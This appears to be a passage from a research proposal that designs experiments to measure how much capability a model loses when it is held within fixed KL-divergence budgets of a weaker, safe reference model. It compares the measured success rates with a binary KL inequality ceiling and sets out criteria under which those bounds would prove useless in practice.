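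The second part would hold a capable model near a weak, safe one at fixed budgets for the whole answer, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 nats. It should start with questions that have a short list of possible answers, so that differences in wording use up little of the budget. Researchers would compare the success rate at each budget with the ceiling from the binary KL inequality. Repeating the test with full written answers would show how much capability the model loses when differences in wording use up more of the budget. Both parts should include tests of harmful behavior, because *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

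The inequalities are theorems, so no result could refute them. A loss beyond the upper limit, or a success rate above the ceiling, would point to a measurement error. But the experiment could show that the limits are useless in practice. For the capable base, the upper limit would be useless if ordinary safety training regularly moved final answers by more than 1.6 nats while accuracy hardly changed, because at that divergence the limit allows accuracy to collapse completely. It would also count against the limit if divergence ranked the models by lost accuracy no better than the number of training steps did.

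For the weak reference, the bound would be a poor predictor of the tax if good methods could not get close to the ceiling even on short answers. Suppose the safe model succeeds 5% of the time, so the ceiling at a budget of 1 nat is 0.556. If the best of several methods reached 0.50, the ceiling would be a good guide to how much capability the constraint removes. If the best method reached only 0.10, although the capable model usually knew the right answer, the ceiling would still be correct but almost useless for estimating how much capability a developer could expect to keep.

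Researchers could use the same models to test Young's first prediction with little extra work. They would measure the safety direction and the directions for eight or more tasks before training, record the sign of each projection, and publish the predicted order of losses. With eight tasks, a random guess has a 1 in 40,320 chance of getting the whole order right.
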